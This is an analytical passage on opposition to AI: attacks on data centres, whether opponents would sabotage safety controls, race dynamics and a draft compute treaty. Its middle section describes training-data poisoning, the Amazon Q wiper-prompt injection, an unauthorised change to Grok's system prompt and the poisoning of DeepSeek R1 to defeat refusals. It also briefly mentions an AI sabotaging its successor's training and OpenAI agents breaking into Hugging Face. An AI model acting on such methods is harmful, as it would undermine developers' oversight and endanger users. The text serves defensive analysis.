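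Neither April attack killed anyone. McCabe (2026) examines both in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Exame reports that the study counts them as terrorism, which it defines as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating a wider public. The study found no links between the attackers and no organised campaign.

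The connection with AI is much looser in some of the other cases. The Vulkangruppe said it wanted to disrupt the fossil-fuel industry and AI's data centres, but most of the people who lost electricity were ordinary Berliners. The cells in Pisa and near Bourges objected to links between research and war. The alleged plotters in Washington had many grievances, including data centres' water use. In Mesa, the 23-year-old defendant allegedly burned himself while attaching an explosive to a circuit breaker and then called emergency services. KJZZ reports no motive, so the case may have less to do with AI than its target suggests.

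Other protests are harder to classify. In July, members of Extinction Rebellion, an environmental group, threw balloons filled with hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. They objected to electricity use and the undemocratic power of a few very rich people. The protest went beyond peaceful demonstration but was very different from firing into a house where a child was sleeping.

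Lubrano sees an escalation in these events, and he may be right. But he also says that nobody has a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases often file them under other headings. Without a consistent count, it is hard to tell whether attacks have become more frequent or journalists have started noticing them. Some older campaigns were also intense. The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, and the Mexican eco-extremist network claimed 48 before its activity declined.

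Threats are far more common than attacks, but still rare among opponents of data centres. The Soufan Center found hundreds of posts with threatening language in its year of monitoring, a small fraction of the total, and many looked like jokes or exaggeration. Most direct threats were against infrastructure. The Miami Herald quotes Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the centre, as saying that threats increasingly name the officials who approve projects. Those officials rarely have the bodyguards that a chief executive can afford.

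### How much opposition slows AI

Physical attacks have had almost no measurable effect on the pace of AI. The fire in Mesa caused $150,000 of damage, while recent investment in new American AI data centres exceeds $500 billion, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). Attacks on power lines can cost more. The Vulkangruppe's 2024 attack stopped production at a Tesla car factory near Berlin for several days, and Tesla estimated the damage at several hundred million euros. But the factory reopened, and an AI company can often move urgent work to another data centre.

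Lawful opposition has blocked or delayed far more. The best-known figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, the security firm that also counted uncensored models. It estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion by the end of June 2025. It later found that hundreds of local opposition groups were active in 42 states by the end of 2025 (quoted in Soufan Center, 2026).

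Opposition has had a much smaller effect than a comparison of these estimates with the investment figure would imply. The two estimates total $162 billion, almost a third of that figure, but of the first $64 billion, opponents blocked $18 billion and only delayed the other $46 billion. The blocked projects equal less than 4 per cent of $500 billion, though the two figures cover different periods, and a project's announced value may include money that the developer would not have spent for years. Shortages of power or financing may also have contributed to the delays. 10a Labs sells security services, so it has an interest in companies taking such risks seriously.

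Even a blocked project may reappear elsewhere. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped its plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. Two months earlier, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, had unanimously refused to annex the site of a large project whose developer wanted city water. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city, and changed the cooling system to use much less water. Opposition changed both projects, but it did not necessarily reduce the total amount of computing.

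Suppose that opponents did permanently block a fixed share, s, of all new and existing capacity, and that capacity would otherwise double every year. The industry would reach any given total later than planned, by

log₂(1/(1 − s)) years

The delay is about eight weeks if s is a tenth and one year if s is a half. The doubling time is only an illustration, but whenever an industry grows fast, removing a constant share of it causes only a short delay. For a longer delay, opponents would have to reduce the growth rate itself, as happened with American nuclear power, where each obstacle made the next plant more expensive.

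State and national laws are more likely to do that than local campaigns, because they leave developers fewer places to build. If many large states copied New York, electricity and land would become more expensive for everyone else. Companies could still build abroad, where American opponents have no vote, but opposition is spreading there too. The Soufan Center reports that Malaysia had its first protest at a data-centre construction site in February 2026.

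Slower construction would delay larger frontier models, but it would do nothing about the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Whether violence helps the cause

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's most extreme members help or hurt the rest. The effect can be positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative if the public blames the whole movement.

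Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, who read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights or climate movement. People supported the moderate group more when the radical group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only made radical demands. But in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff had found that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out. Both results can be true if people can tell the two groups apart, because they may dislike the radicals and therefore prefer the moderates.

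Evidence from outside the laboratory is less encouraging for radicals. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) estimated that violent black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 election, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) compared 106 nonviolent campaigns for aims such as overthrowing a government and found that an armed wing had no consistent effect on success, but tended to reduce the number of participants.

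None of these studies concerns AI, and most of the experimental evidence is about damage to property. Shooting at a family's home is likely to repel more people than damaging property does. Campaigners for a pause are especially at risk of being associated with the violence, because they warn of human extinction, as Moreno-Gama's alleged writings did, and the public may not distinguish between them. Local opponents of data centres are at less risk because their complaints are about bills and water. New York adopted its moratorium about three months after the April attacks, so the violence evidently did not discredit the whole cause. The moratorium is not evidence that the violence helped, since the state justified it by electricity costs and environmental protection.

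### How companies have responded

Companies have offered better terms to people who live near their data centres. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres don't raise other customers' bills, to replace more water than it uses, and not to ask for local tax breaks. If companies keep such promises, they will address many of the complaints that the Soufan Center found online and may reduce opposition without slowing construction.

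The industry has also tried to persuade voters. Crawford (2026), in *Data Centers Strike Back*, traced a television advertisement in Washington to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose board includes people from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The advertisement promised jobs, lower bills and clean energy, and a version in Oregon differed only in the name of the state. The campaign bought 267 slots on one station for $243,425. By Crawford's own figures, the advertisements began on 26 October, more than a week before the midterm elections, although Crawford, a political commentator, presents them as a reaction to the defeat of the industry's candidates in those elections.

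Some of the industry's money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its early backers included Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Such spending is legal, but it could strengthen the belief that ordinary politics cannot restrain AI companies, a belief extremists already use to justify violence. Lubrano recommends better protection for likely targets and serious discussions between companies and their peaceful critics. Microsoft's promises address material grievances, but not the fear that the company's product may kill everyone.

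## Whether opponents of AI would tamper with safety controls

Someone who thinks a company's product may kill everyone has a motive to stop the company. A few people might prefer to do so by disabling the product's safety controls so that it fails in public.

Someone who tampers for this reason wants the system to do harm, either to discredit the technology or to speed up the collapse of a society they want to end.

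Degrading a model only makes it worse at its job. A model that writes faulty code may still refuse to help build a bomb. Burning down a data centre may stop one project, but it doesn't loosen the safety controls on any other. Hobbyists who strip the refusals from an open-weight model for their own use do remove safety controls, but they want the model to work.

### Why an opponent might do it

Disasters can change policy faster than warnings. Campaigners had warned about nuclear reactors for years, but Italians voted against nuclear power only after the Chernobyl explosion. An opponent of AI could conclude that a small disaster now would prevent a much larger one later.

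For anyone who expects human extinction, simple arithmetic seems to support tampering that causes a smaller disaster. If a disaster killed 1,000 people but made extinction one percentage point less likely, it would save 80 million lives on average, or 1 per cent of eight billion. The same calculation would still favour a disaster that killed a million people, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation. It also depends entirely on a guess about how governments would react.

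The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, are a possible precedent. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, posted them, and suggested that he wanted to revive support for his troubled vaccine programme. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove the case. If the FBI is right, an insider caused the kind of harm he worked to prevent, partly so that people would take the danger seriously.

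Extremists who welcome the collapse of civilisation have a simpler motive for tampering, because they would count the harm it caused as a success. But most of them attack targets they can reach, such as power cables and building sites, and few are likely to have the skills to alter an AI system.

Dissenting employees have the skills and access to tamper with safety controls. Suppose that 5,000 people across the industry could disable an important control, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of doing so out of opposition to AI. The chance that at least one of them does it is then about 5 per cent a year. Both numbers are invented, but they illustrate how tampering could be a real risk even if nearly every employee would find the idea appalling. The outcome depends on the person with the most extreme judgement, as in the unilateralist's curse.

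### Why most opponents would not

Tampering could cause the catastrophe that the person fears, so the more dangerous they think AI is, the worse the plan looks to them. Suppose again that a disaster would make extinction one percentage point less likely by frightening governments into action. If the system also had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction once its controls were off, the expected benefit would disappear.

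Saboteurs have sometimes tried to avoid causing a wider disaster. In December 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who worked at the Koeberg nuclear power station in South Africa, planted four bombs there for the African National Congress. He and his commanders chose a time before the reactors started up, so that the explosions would not release radiation. The attack delayed the project and killed nobody.

This restraint is weaker among people who think AI is overrated. Someone who sees chatbots as a fraud, or who mainly resents losing work to them, may expect a failure to cause only embarrassment, and could easily be wrong about what the system would do.

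Exposure would also ruin the cause. A disaster large enough to change the law would bring investigators, and if they found the culprit, the company could say that its controls had worked until an activist broke them. The plan succeeds only if it stays secret, whereas a whistleblower can gain credibility by being known. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn about the dangers of their companies' work, and it won attention that they would have lost by tampering.

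It is also unclear what opponents would gain by tampering. AI companies have had serious failures that their opponents did not cause, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. Campaigners who want a scandal can publicise these failures without the risks of tampering.

These reasons should persuade any organisation that wants public support. They matter much less to an isolated employee in a personal crisis, or to an extremist who has given up on winning the public over.

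### The nearest cases

Four incidents come close to the scenario, but none has all of its features:

| Incident | Was the person hostile to AI? | What did they alter? | What did they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Yes, by the group's own account | Possible training data | Worse models |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Not as far as is known | A coding assistant's instructions | To embarrass Amazon |
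| Grok, 2025 | No sign of it | A chatbot's instructions | Slanted political answers |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | No | Possible training data | A way past the model's refusals |

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to help feed faulty material to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. The group says on its website that it agrees with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Futurism quotes the group as saying "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

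An anonymous member of the group told The Register that people at major American AI companies were taking part in the project. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) puts the size of the group at five. If the member's account is true, dissenting insiders have already moved from criticism to sabotage, but it rests on that one source. The group's method needs no special access, so the project is not evidence that its members would misuse their jobs.

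The member rejected regulation because "there's no way to stop the advance of this technology". AI had already spread around the world, the member argued, so only "weapons" remained. Belief in inevitability usually leads people to join the race or give up, but it led this member to sabotage. The reasoning is weak, because if nobody can stop a technology that has spread worldwide, it is hard to see how a stream of bad data could.

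Poison Fountain tries to degrade models, not to tamper with their safety controls, though bad data could in principle also weaken safety training as a side effect. Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a finished model on code with hidden security flaws made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. But they used a concentrated set of such examples, whereas Poison Fountain's output would be a tiny fraction of a model's training data. Ordinary bugs also may not have the same effect as hidden security flaws.

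*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports invented facts, broken logic or other defects in 66.5 per cent of the code samples it examined from Poison Fountain. A public set of filters for training data still accepted 93.6 per cent of the code, almost the same as the 95.0 per cent it accepted of real code. The filters check whether a document looks like good code, but not whether it is correct.

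The researchers also looked for the output of Poison Fountain and two tools that trap data collectors in endless generated pages. They found 564 such documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that many developers use. One page from a trap had reached a published training set. This shows that the material can get into training data, but not that it has harmed a model. AI companies may also use stricter filters than the public ones.

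The figure of 564 is less alarming than it may look beside a result from Anthropic researchers, who found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Hundreds of documents with unrelated mistakes would not have a comparable effect.

Few opponents of AI seem to be working on tampering with safety controls. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of these, or 4.6 per cent, involved data poisoning. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, the most common action was altering images so that models would learn less from them, which artists mostly do to protect their own work. The researchers counted Nightshade, a popular tool that alters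 images to mislead models, as this kind of alteration rather than as data poisoning, so a broader definition of poisoning would give a higher figure.

Within the same community, people who posted about such actions were less likely than others to post abuse, so companies and the police can't identify likely saboteurs by looking for the angriest posts.

The idea has become more popular since. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group about poisoning had 46,000 followers after about seven months. Such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary. A search summary can repeat text from current web pages, so the prank is not evidence that anybody changed a trained model.

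Supporters see data poisoning as a form of protest. An article in Stuff (2026) places it in a tradition that includes the Montgomery bus boycott and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. The boycott is a poor comparison, because Rosa Parks broke the law openly and accepted arrest, while poisoned data works only if nobody notices it. The salt is a closer comparison, but it affected the hotels' guests. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* similarly objects that the harm would fall on patients and customers, because large commercial models are hard to poison, while hospitals and banks may use systems with narrower data and fewer checks.

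### Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025 a hacker got an unauthorised change into the extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, and Amazon sent it out in an official release. The change added an instruction for the assistant to delete users' files and their resources in Amazon's cloud. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), though that is not the number who received the altered version.

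Nobody seems to have lost any files. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a notice from Amazon's cloud business, says that a mistake in the code stopped it from running. The hacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose. That claim is consistent with the notice, but only the hacker knows whether it is true.

The hacker told 404 Media (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*) that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", precautions that look impressive but achieve little. This was a small-scale provocation, in which someone alters an AI product so that its failure will embarrass the company. The provocation worked. Fortune (2025) reports that the altered version passed Amazon's checks and that the incident alarmed security specialists and software developers.

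But the hacker's complaint was about Amazon's security, and nothing suggests the hacker wanted to discredit AI in general. The hacker also added a dangerous instruction rather than disabling an existing control. If the defect was deliberate, as claimed, the incident even supports the view that people who want to make a point avoid causing a disaster. It is much stronger evidence that outsiders can gain access, because someone who didn't work at Amazon changed the instructions given to an AI agent on other people's computers.

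### Grok's instructions

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Like other chatbots, it receives standing instructions from its developer, called a system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed those instructions. Grok then began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user had wanted a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

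xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it broke the company's policies. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. In that case the instructions had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Neither change looks like the work of somebody hostile to AI.

The May incident is the best evidence that an insider could tamper with a widely used system. xAI admitted in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) that somebody had bypassed its review process for changes to the system's instructions. That process was itself a safety control. The company responded with tighter controls, promising new checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review and publishing the instructions so that outsiders could inspect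 them.

Users noticed the problem within hours because the answers were absurd. A subtler change, such as one that made Grok slightly more likely to help with hacking, might have lasted much longer. The public also has only xAI's account of what happened, and blaming a rogue employee is convenient for any company whose product fails. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what became of the staff involved, and Gizmodo called the culprit's identity a mystery.

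### DeepSeek's refusals

The incident that came closest to disabling a safety control was the work of a security researcher, not an opponent of AI. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on how attackers could secretly corrupt AI models, describes how the researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, placed text in public collections of code that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit what the model had learned to get past its refusals. The report relies on an account that Pliny helped to write, so the evidence is not independent. If the account is accurate, one person with no access to DeepSeek weakened a leading model's safeguards, and an opponent of AI could have done the same.

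### How little an empty record proves

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an opponent of AI disabling safety controls, though one may have happened without attracting much attention. Even if none has happened in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, that would be weak evidence about the future.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has rarely or never happened. If it has happened in s of the last n years, the chance that it happens next year is

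(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no events in four years, the rule gives a probability of 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Because it assumes no prior knowledge, it gives even odds for the first year, which is too high for an act that most opponents have good reasons to avoid. The result also depends on when the count begins. Starting with the arson at Meudon in November 2025 covers only about one year and gives 33 per cent, while ten years without events would give 8 per cent.

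Another method drops the starting assumption and estimates the highest rate at which a record with no events would not be surprising. If such events happen at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in four years is exp(−4λ). This equals 5 per cent when λ is about 0.75, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. At that rate, the chance of at least one event next year would be 53 per cent. Four years without an event are therefore compatible with an annual risk anywhere from close to zero to about one in two.

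The bound rises if some cases stay hidden, to 1.5 events a year if the public learned of only half of them and to 7.5 if it learned of a tenth. Companies have little reason to announce an attempt they stopped. TechSpot's *Amazon's AI coding assistant exposed nearly 1 million users* reports that Amazon initially missed the change to Q and made no announcement when it withdrew the altered version. According to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, the company acknowledged the problem on 23 July, six days after the release.

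A person who tampers to discredit AI wants the public to see the failure but not its cause, so a successful case might already be on record as an ordinary malfunction. The lack of known cases is good evidence against frequent, obvious attacks, but almost no evidence against rare or well-hidden ones.

### Who could do it, and what would stop them

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker who might corrupt a model. They think governments are the most likely, because governments have the money, the skills and a record of similar operations. They rate insiders, including employees with ideological motives or personal grievances, as moderately likely. They think terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed. The fourth kind is an AI system with its own goals, which might interfere with the training of its successor, though they doubt that current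 models can do this. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware.

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. They have no separate category for opponents of AI, who would usually be either insiders or outsiders with few resources. Outsiders can put corrupt material on the public internet, but they cannot control whether a company collects it, whether it gets through the filters, or what the model learns from it. They might make a model somewhat worse, but disabling a particular safeguard when they chose would be much harder. Insiders can reach the private data that companies use in the later stages of training, which may receive less scrutiny, and they may know what the company's filters look for.

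Some insiders could tamper with safety controls without altering the model itself, as the person who changed Grok's instructions did. Filters and monitoring are ordinary software, so switching them off may take less skill than corrupting a neural network. The change would also be easier to find and reverse.

The law deters tampering, but it could be clearer. American prosecutors can use the Economic Espionage Act when a foreign government is involved. Against other insiders, they would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether that act covers employees who corrupt a model using their legitimate access.

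Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences:

- Secure infrastructure prevents unauthorised changes. At least two people should approve any change to the training data or any new release, and nobody should be able to alter the logs.
- Data auditing looks for corrupt material before training and records where each document came from.
- Model auditing tests the finished model and examines its weights for signs of hidden behaviour.
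- AI control assumes that the model may be compromised anyway. The company monitors what it does, limits its tasks and keeps it away from systems it could damage.

Requiring a second person to approve changes is probably the best defence against a lone dissenter, who would then have to deceive or recruit a colleague. It would also have addressed the failure xAI described. The rule has to cover the filters and monitoring as well as the model, or an insider could first switch off the monitoring that detects tampering.

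Data auditing is less reassuring. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. An attacker would then need a thousand times as much poisoned text, but for a very large model that would still be only about three millionths of the training data. Their example assumes that results from much smaller models hold at that size. They also point out that real filters discard useful text too, so a company can't make them stricter without harming the model somewhat.

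Testing a model from the outside may miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so Banerjee and Aarne want auditors to examine the weights too. They consider all four defences underdeveloped and expect companies to resist some of them, because extra approvals and records slow down the work.

Companies could also reduce the motive for tampering. Employees who can report a danger to a regulator or the public without losing their careers have less reason to think sabotage is their only option. Stricter security can undermine this if managers treat every critic as a threat, since the employees who object most strongly are often the ones who have noticed a problem.

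### What it would mean for inevitability

Tampering adds a route to unconstrained AI that the five-step argument leaves out. Even if every developer were careful, an opponent could still remove the limits. The result would usually be temporary. xAI could reverse the change to Grok, and Amazon could replace the altered version of Q, because both companies still controlled their products. A lasting loss of control would require something more, such as a model able to resist being shut down, or the release of the altered weights. After AWS removed the altered version of Q from distribution, the harmful code remained on every computer where it was already installed until the owner updated the software. With an open-weight model, many owners might never replace a corrupted copy.

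Tampering could also make unconstrained AI less likely overall. Suppose that the yearly chance of unconstrained AI is 1 per cent without tampering, and that opponents add 0.2 percentage points. The chance over 50 years rises from 39 to 45 per cent. But if a failed attempt in the tenth year led to security measures that halved the combined risk from then on, the 50-year chance would be 30 per cent, lower than the 39 per cent without tampering. These inputs are invented too, and the result depends on the first serious attempt being survivable.

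The aftermath of the anthrax letters suggests that the reaction to an AI disaster might be mixed. Congress tightened the rules on who could possess dangerous organisms, but the government also spent billions of dollars on defence against biological weapons. That money paid for new laboratories and increased the number of people working with these organisms. Governments might likewise restrict private AI developers while paying for more powerful systems of their own.

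Lawful critics of AI could lose the most from a confirmed case of tampering. American agencies already appear to connect anti-AI sentiment with possible terrorism, and such a case would strengthen that suspicion. Companies might also give outside testers less access and watch their own employees more closely. Both groups find faults that a company has missed or would prefer to keep quiet, so these restrictions could leave safety controls weaker than before. The consequences would depend heavily on who investigated the incident, because a company examining its own failure has a strong incentive to blame a saboteur.

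## Whether developers can be held back

The fourth step of the inevitability argument is that nothing will stop every developer who is both able and willing. Its defenders usually appeal to competition. Each company or country might prefer that everybody slowed down, but none dares to do so alone, because its rivals would carry on and win. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part, saying he believes the race would happen even without him.

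### When racing pays

Whether that reasoning is sound depends on what the competitors stand to gain and lose. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, an essay for AI Impacts, compares three simple games between two players who each own ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit. In the first game, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the second, any building destroys all that both players own. In the third, there is a 50 per cent chance of destruction, and if the players survive, they are back in the first game. The table gives one player's expected gain or loss:

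| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Only I build | Only my rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If building carries no risk of destruction, my rival and I each do better by building, regardless of what the other does, yet we both end up worse off than if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If building is certain to bring destruction, it is never the better choice. If the chance is 50 per cent, each of us does best by matching the other, which makes the game a coordination problem. Neither of us then has a reason to change if we both hold back, but the same is true if we both build.

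Grace's numbers also show where one game turns into another. If d is the chance of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20d, so it stops paying when d passes 45 per cent. If my rival is building anyway, joining in pays until d reaches 90 per cent. Between these two values the players face a coordination problem, and I should hold back if the chance that my rival will do so is greater than

0.9/d − 1

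The more dangerous both players think AI is, the less they need to trust each other to hold back. At a 50 per cent risk, I would need to be 80 per cent sure my rival would hold back, but at a 70 per cent risk I would need to be only 29 per cent sure.

Grace made up these payoffs, and she points out that human extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the cost of the research. If destruction meant a loss of 1,000 units, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 0.9 per cent. The threshold for building alongside a rival would stay at 90 per cent, because the rival exposes a developer to the danger whether or not that developer also builds. Most estimates of the risk lie between those two values, so on these assumptions the race to build superintelligence is a coordination problem.

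Restraint is easier to sustain in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if both players think the danger is high enough to prefer waiting. If one thinks the danger is negligible, it will build, and a rival that puts the danger at 60 per cent will then build too. A single optimist can therefore start a race among other developers who would all have preferred to wait.

### Cutting corners

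Developers can also stay in a race and skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice with n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

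Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Each team cuts its safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

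s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both make the winner less careful. A larger µ makes it more careful, because skill then matters more than haste.

The formulas for the other cases take longer to derive. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and µ is 2, so that the most capable team could be twice as far ahead of the least capable as it could get by dropping every precaution:

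| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the figures for five teams to 20, 44 and 45 per cent. Adding teams usually makes things worse, but it can help when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

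Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that teams are in more danger when they know each other's capabilities. In their model, if every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as it can while staying ahead of the second. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it therefore accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while a team that knew nothing about its rivals might have been far more careful.

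AI companies are close to the model's public case because they publish their test scores. But the model leaves out agreements not to build, which require each side to check on the other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust. The model's result is a reason for developers to be careful about what they disclose. Proof that a rival is keeping a promise should reduce the danger, but news that the rival is three months behind may increase it.

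### Whether there has to be a race

Grace doubts that AI is a race at all for anyone who thinks it will probably kill everyone, since nobody would gain from building it first. Her friends usually answer that if there is even a small chance of surviving, the whole future depends on whose values the AI serves, so the more responsible side should try to win.

Grace built a spreadsheet to test this answer. In one of her cases, my opponent puts all its effort into speed, and a carelessly built AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. If I put all my effort into safety, my chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero, but half of my safety work also benefits my opponent. Grace finds that I should still choose safety, even though my opponent is somewhat more likely than I am to misuse a success. If risk fell in proportion to safety work, my choice would cut the chance of doom from 7 to 3.5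 per cent. The model shows that a rival's haste is not always a reason to hurry, but Grace admits that it is probably not very good, and its result depends on the opponent using my safety research.

Grace also disputes the idea that only a world government could achieve coordination. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand, without any treaty, because eating it is in nobody's interest. If people saw dangerous AI the same way, accurate information might be enough. This comparison is too hopeful for AI that looks profitable until shortly before it becomes dangerous, and Grace concedes that information would not restrain people who are irrational or have unusual values. Stigma and similar laws in many countries could still reduce the number of developers who have to be stopped by force.

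She also questions the common American claim that "we" cannot slow down because China would not. If that were true, China would be well placed to propose that both slow down, since the United States would agree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) goes further, arguing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warning that American policy could provoke the race it is supposed to win. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

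If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, the race to superintelligence is partly an American belief, much as the German atomic bomb was in 1939. Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American ones, but trying to sell competitive models is different from trying to reach superintelligence first. A government cannot easily tell the two apart from outside, and it may not want to risk its security by assuming the milder aim.

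### A treaty with verified limits

In Grace's game, confidence that the other side will hold back can be enough to end the race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that tries to create that confidence. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, propose limits on the computing used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform:

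| Computing used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Further training of an existing model would be capped lower, at 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. People could continue to use existing models, but nobody could train new ones with as much compute.

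Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Nvidia designs most of these chips and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines made only by ASML in the Netherlands. States would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

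A group of sixteen H100s fits the limits fairly well. At half their top speed, they perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. An owner who kept them hidden would reach the monitored level in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the prohibited one.

Research is harder to police. Scher and colleagues would ban work on better general training methods, because these would let people build equally capable AI with less computing. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to learn what those people are doing. This monitoring could still miss secret work. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed as many people and went unproven for well over a decade. A secret AI project would need far fewer people, but unlike a biological weapons programme, it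 would also need chips that inspectors would be looking for.

Critics also fear that tracking chips and watching researchers would help governments become authoritarian. Scher and colleagues accept that some of these powers could be abused, but reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power even more. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near and somebody can control it, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger.

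The draft treaty would start with only the United States and China, so it avoids the weakness of treaties that need every country's consent. The two would govern it together and have to agree on every major decision. Other countries that stayed outside and tried to build superintelligence would face trade restrictions and, as a last resort, attacks on their facilities, so the treaty would bind small countries even without their consent. Either founder could withdraw after 12 months' notice. It would have to spend those months helping to ensure that it could not build superintelligence after leaving, but nobody could make a nuclear power hand over its chips. A treaty between the superpowers can therefore reassure each that the other is complying, but it can't force either to keep complying.

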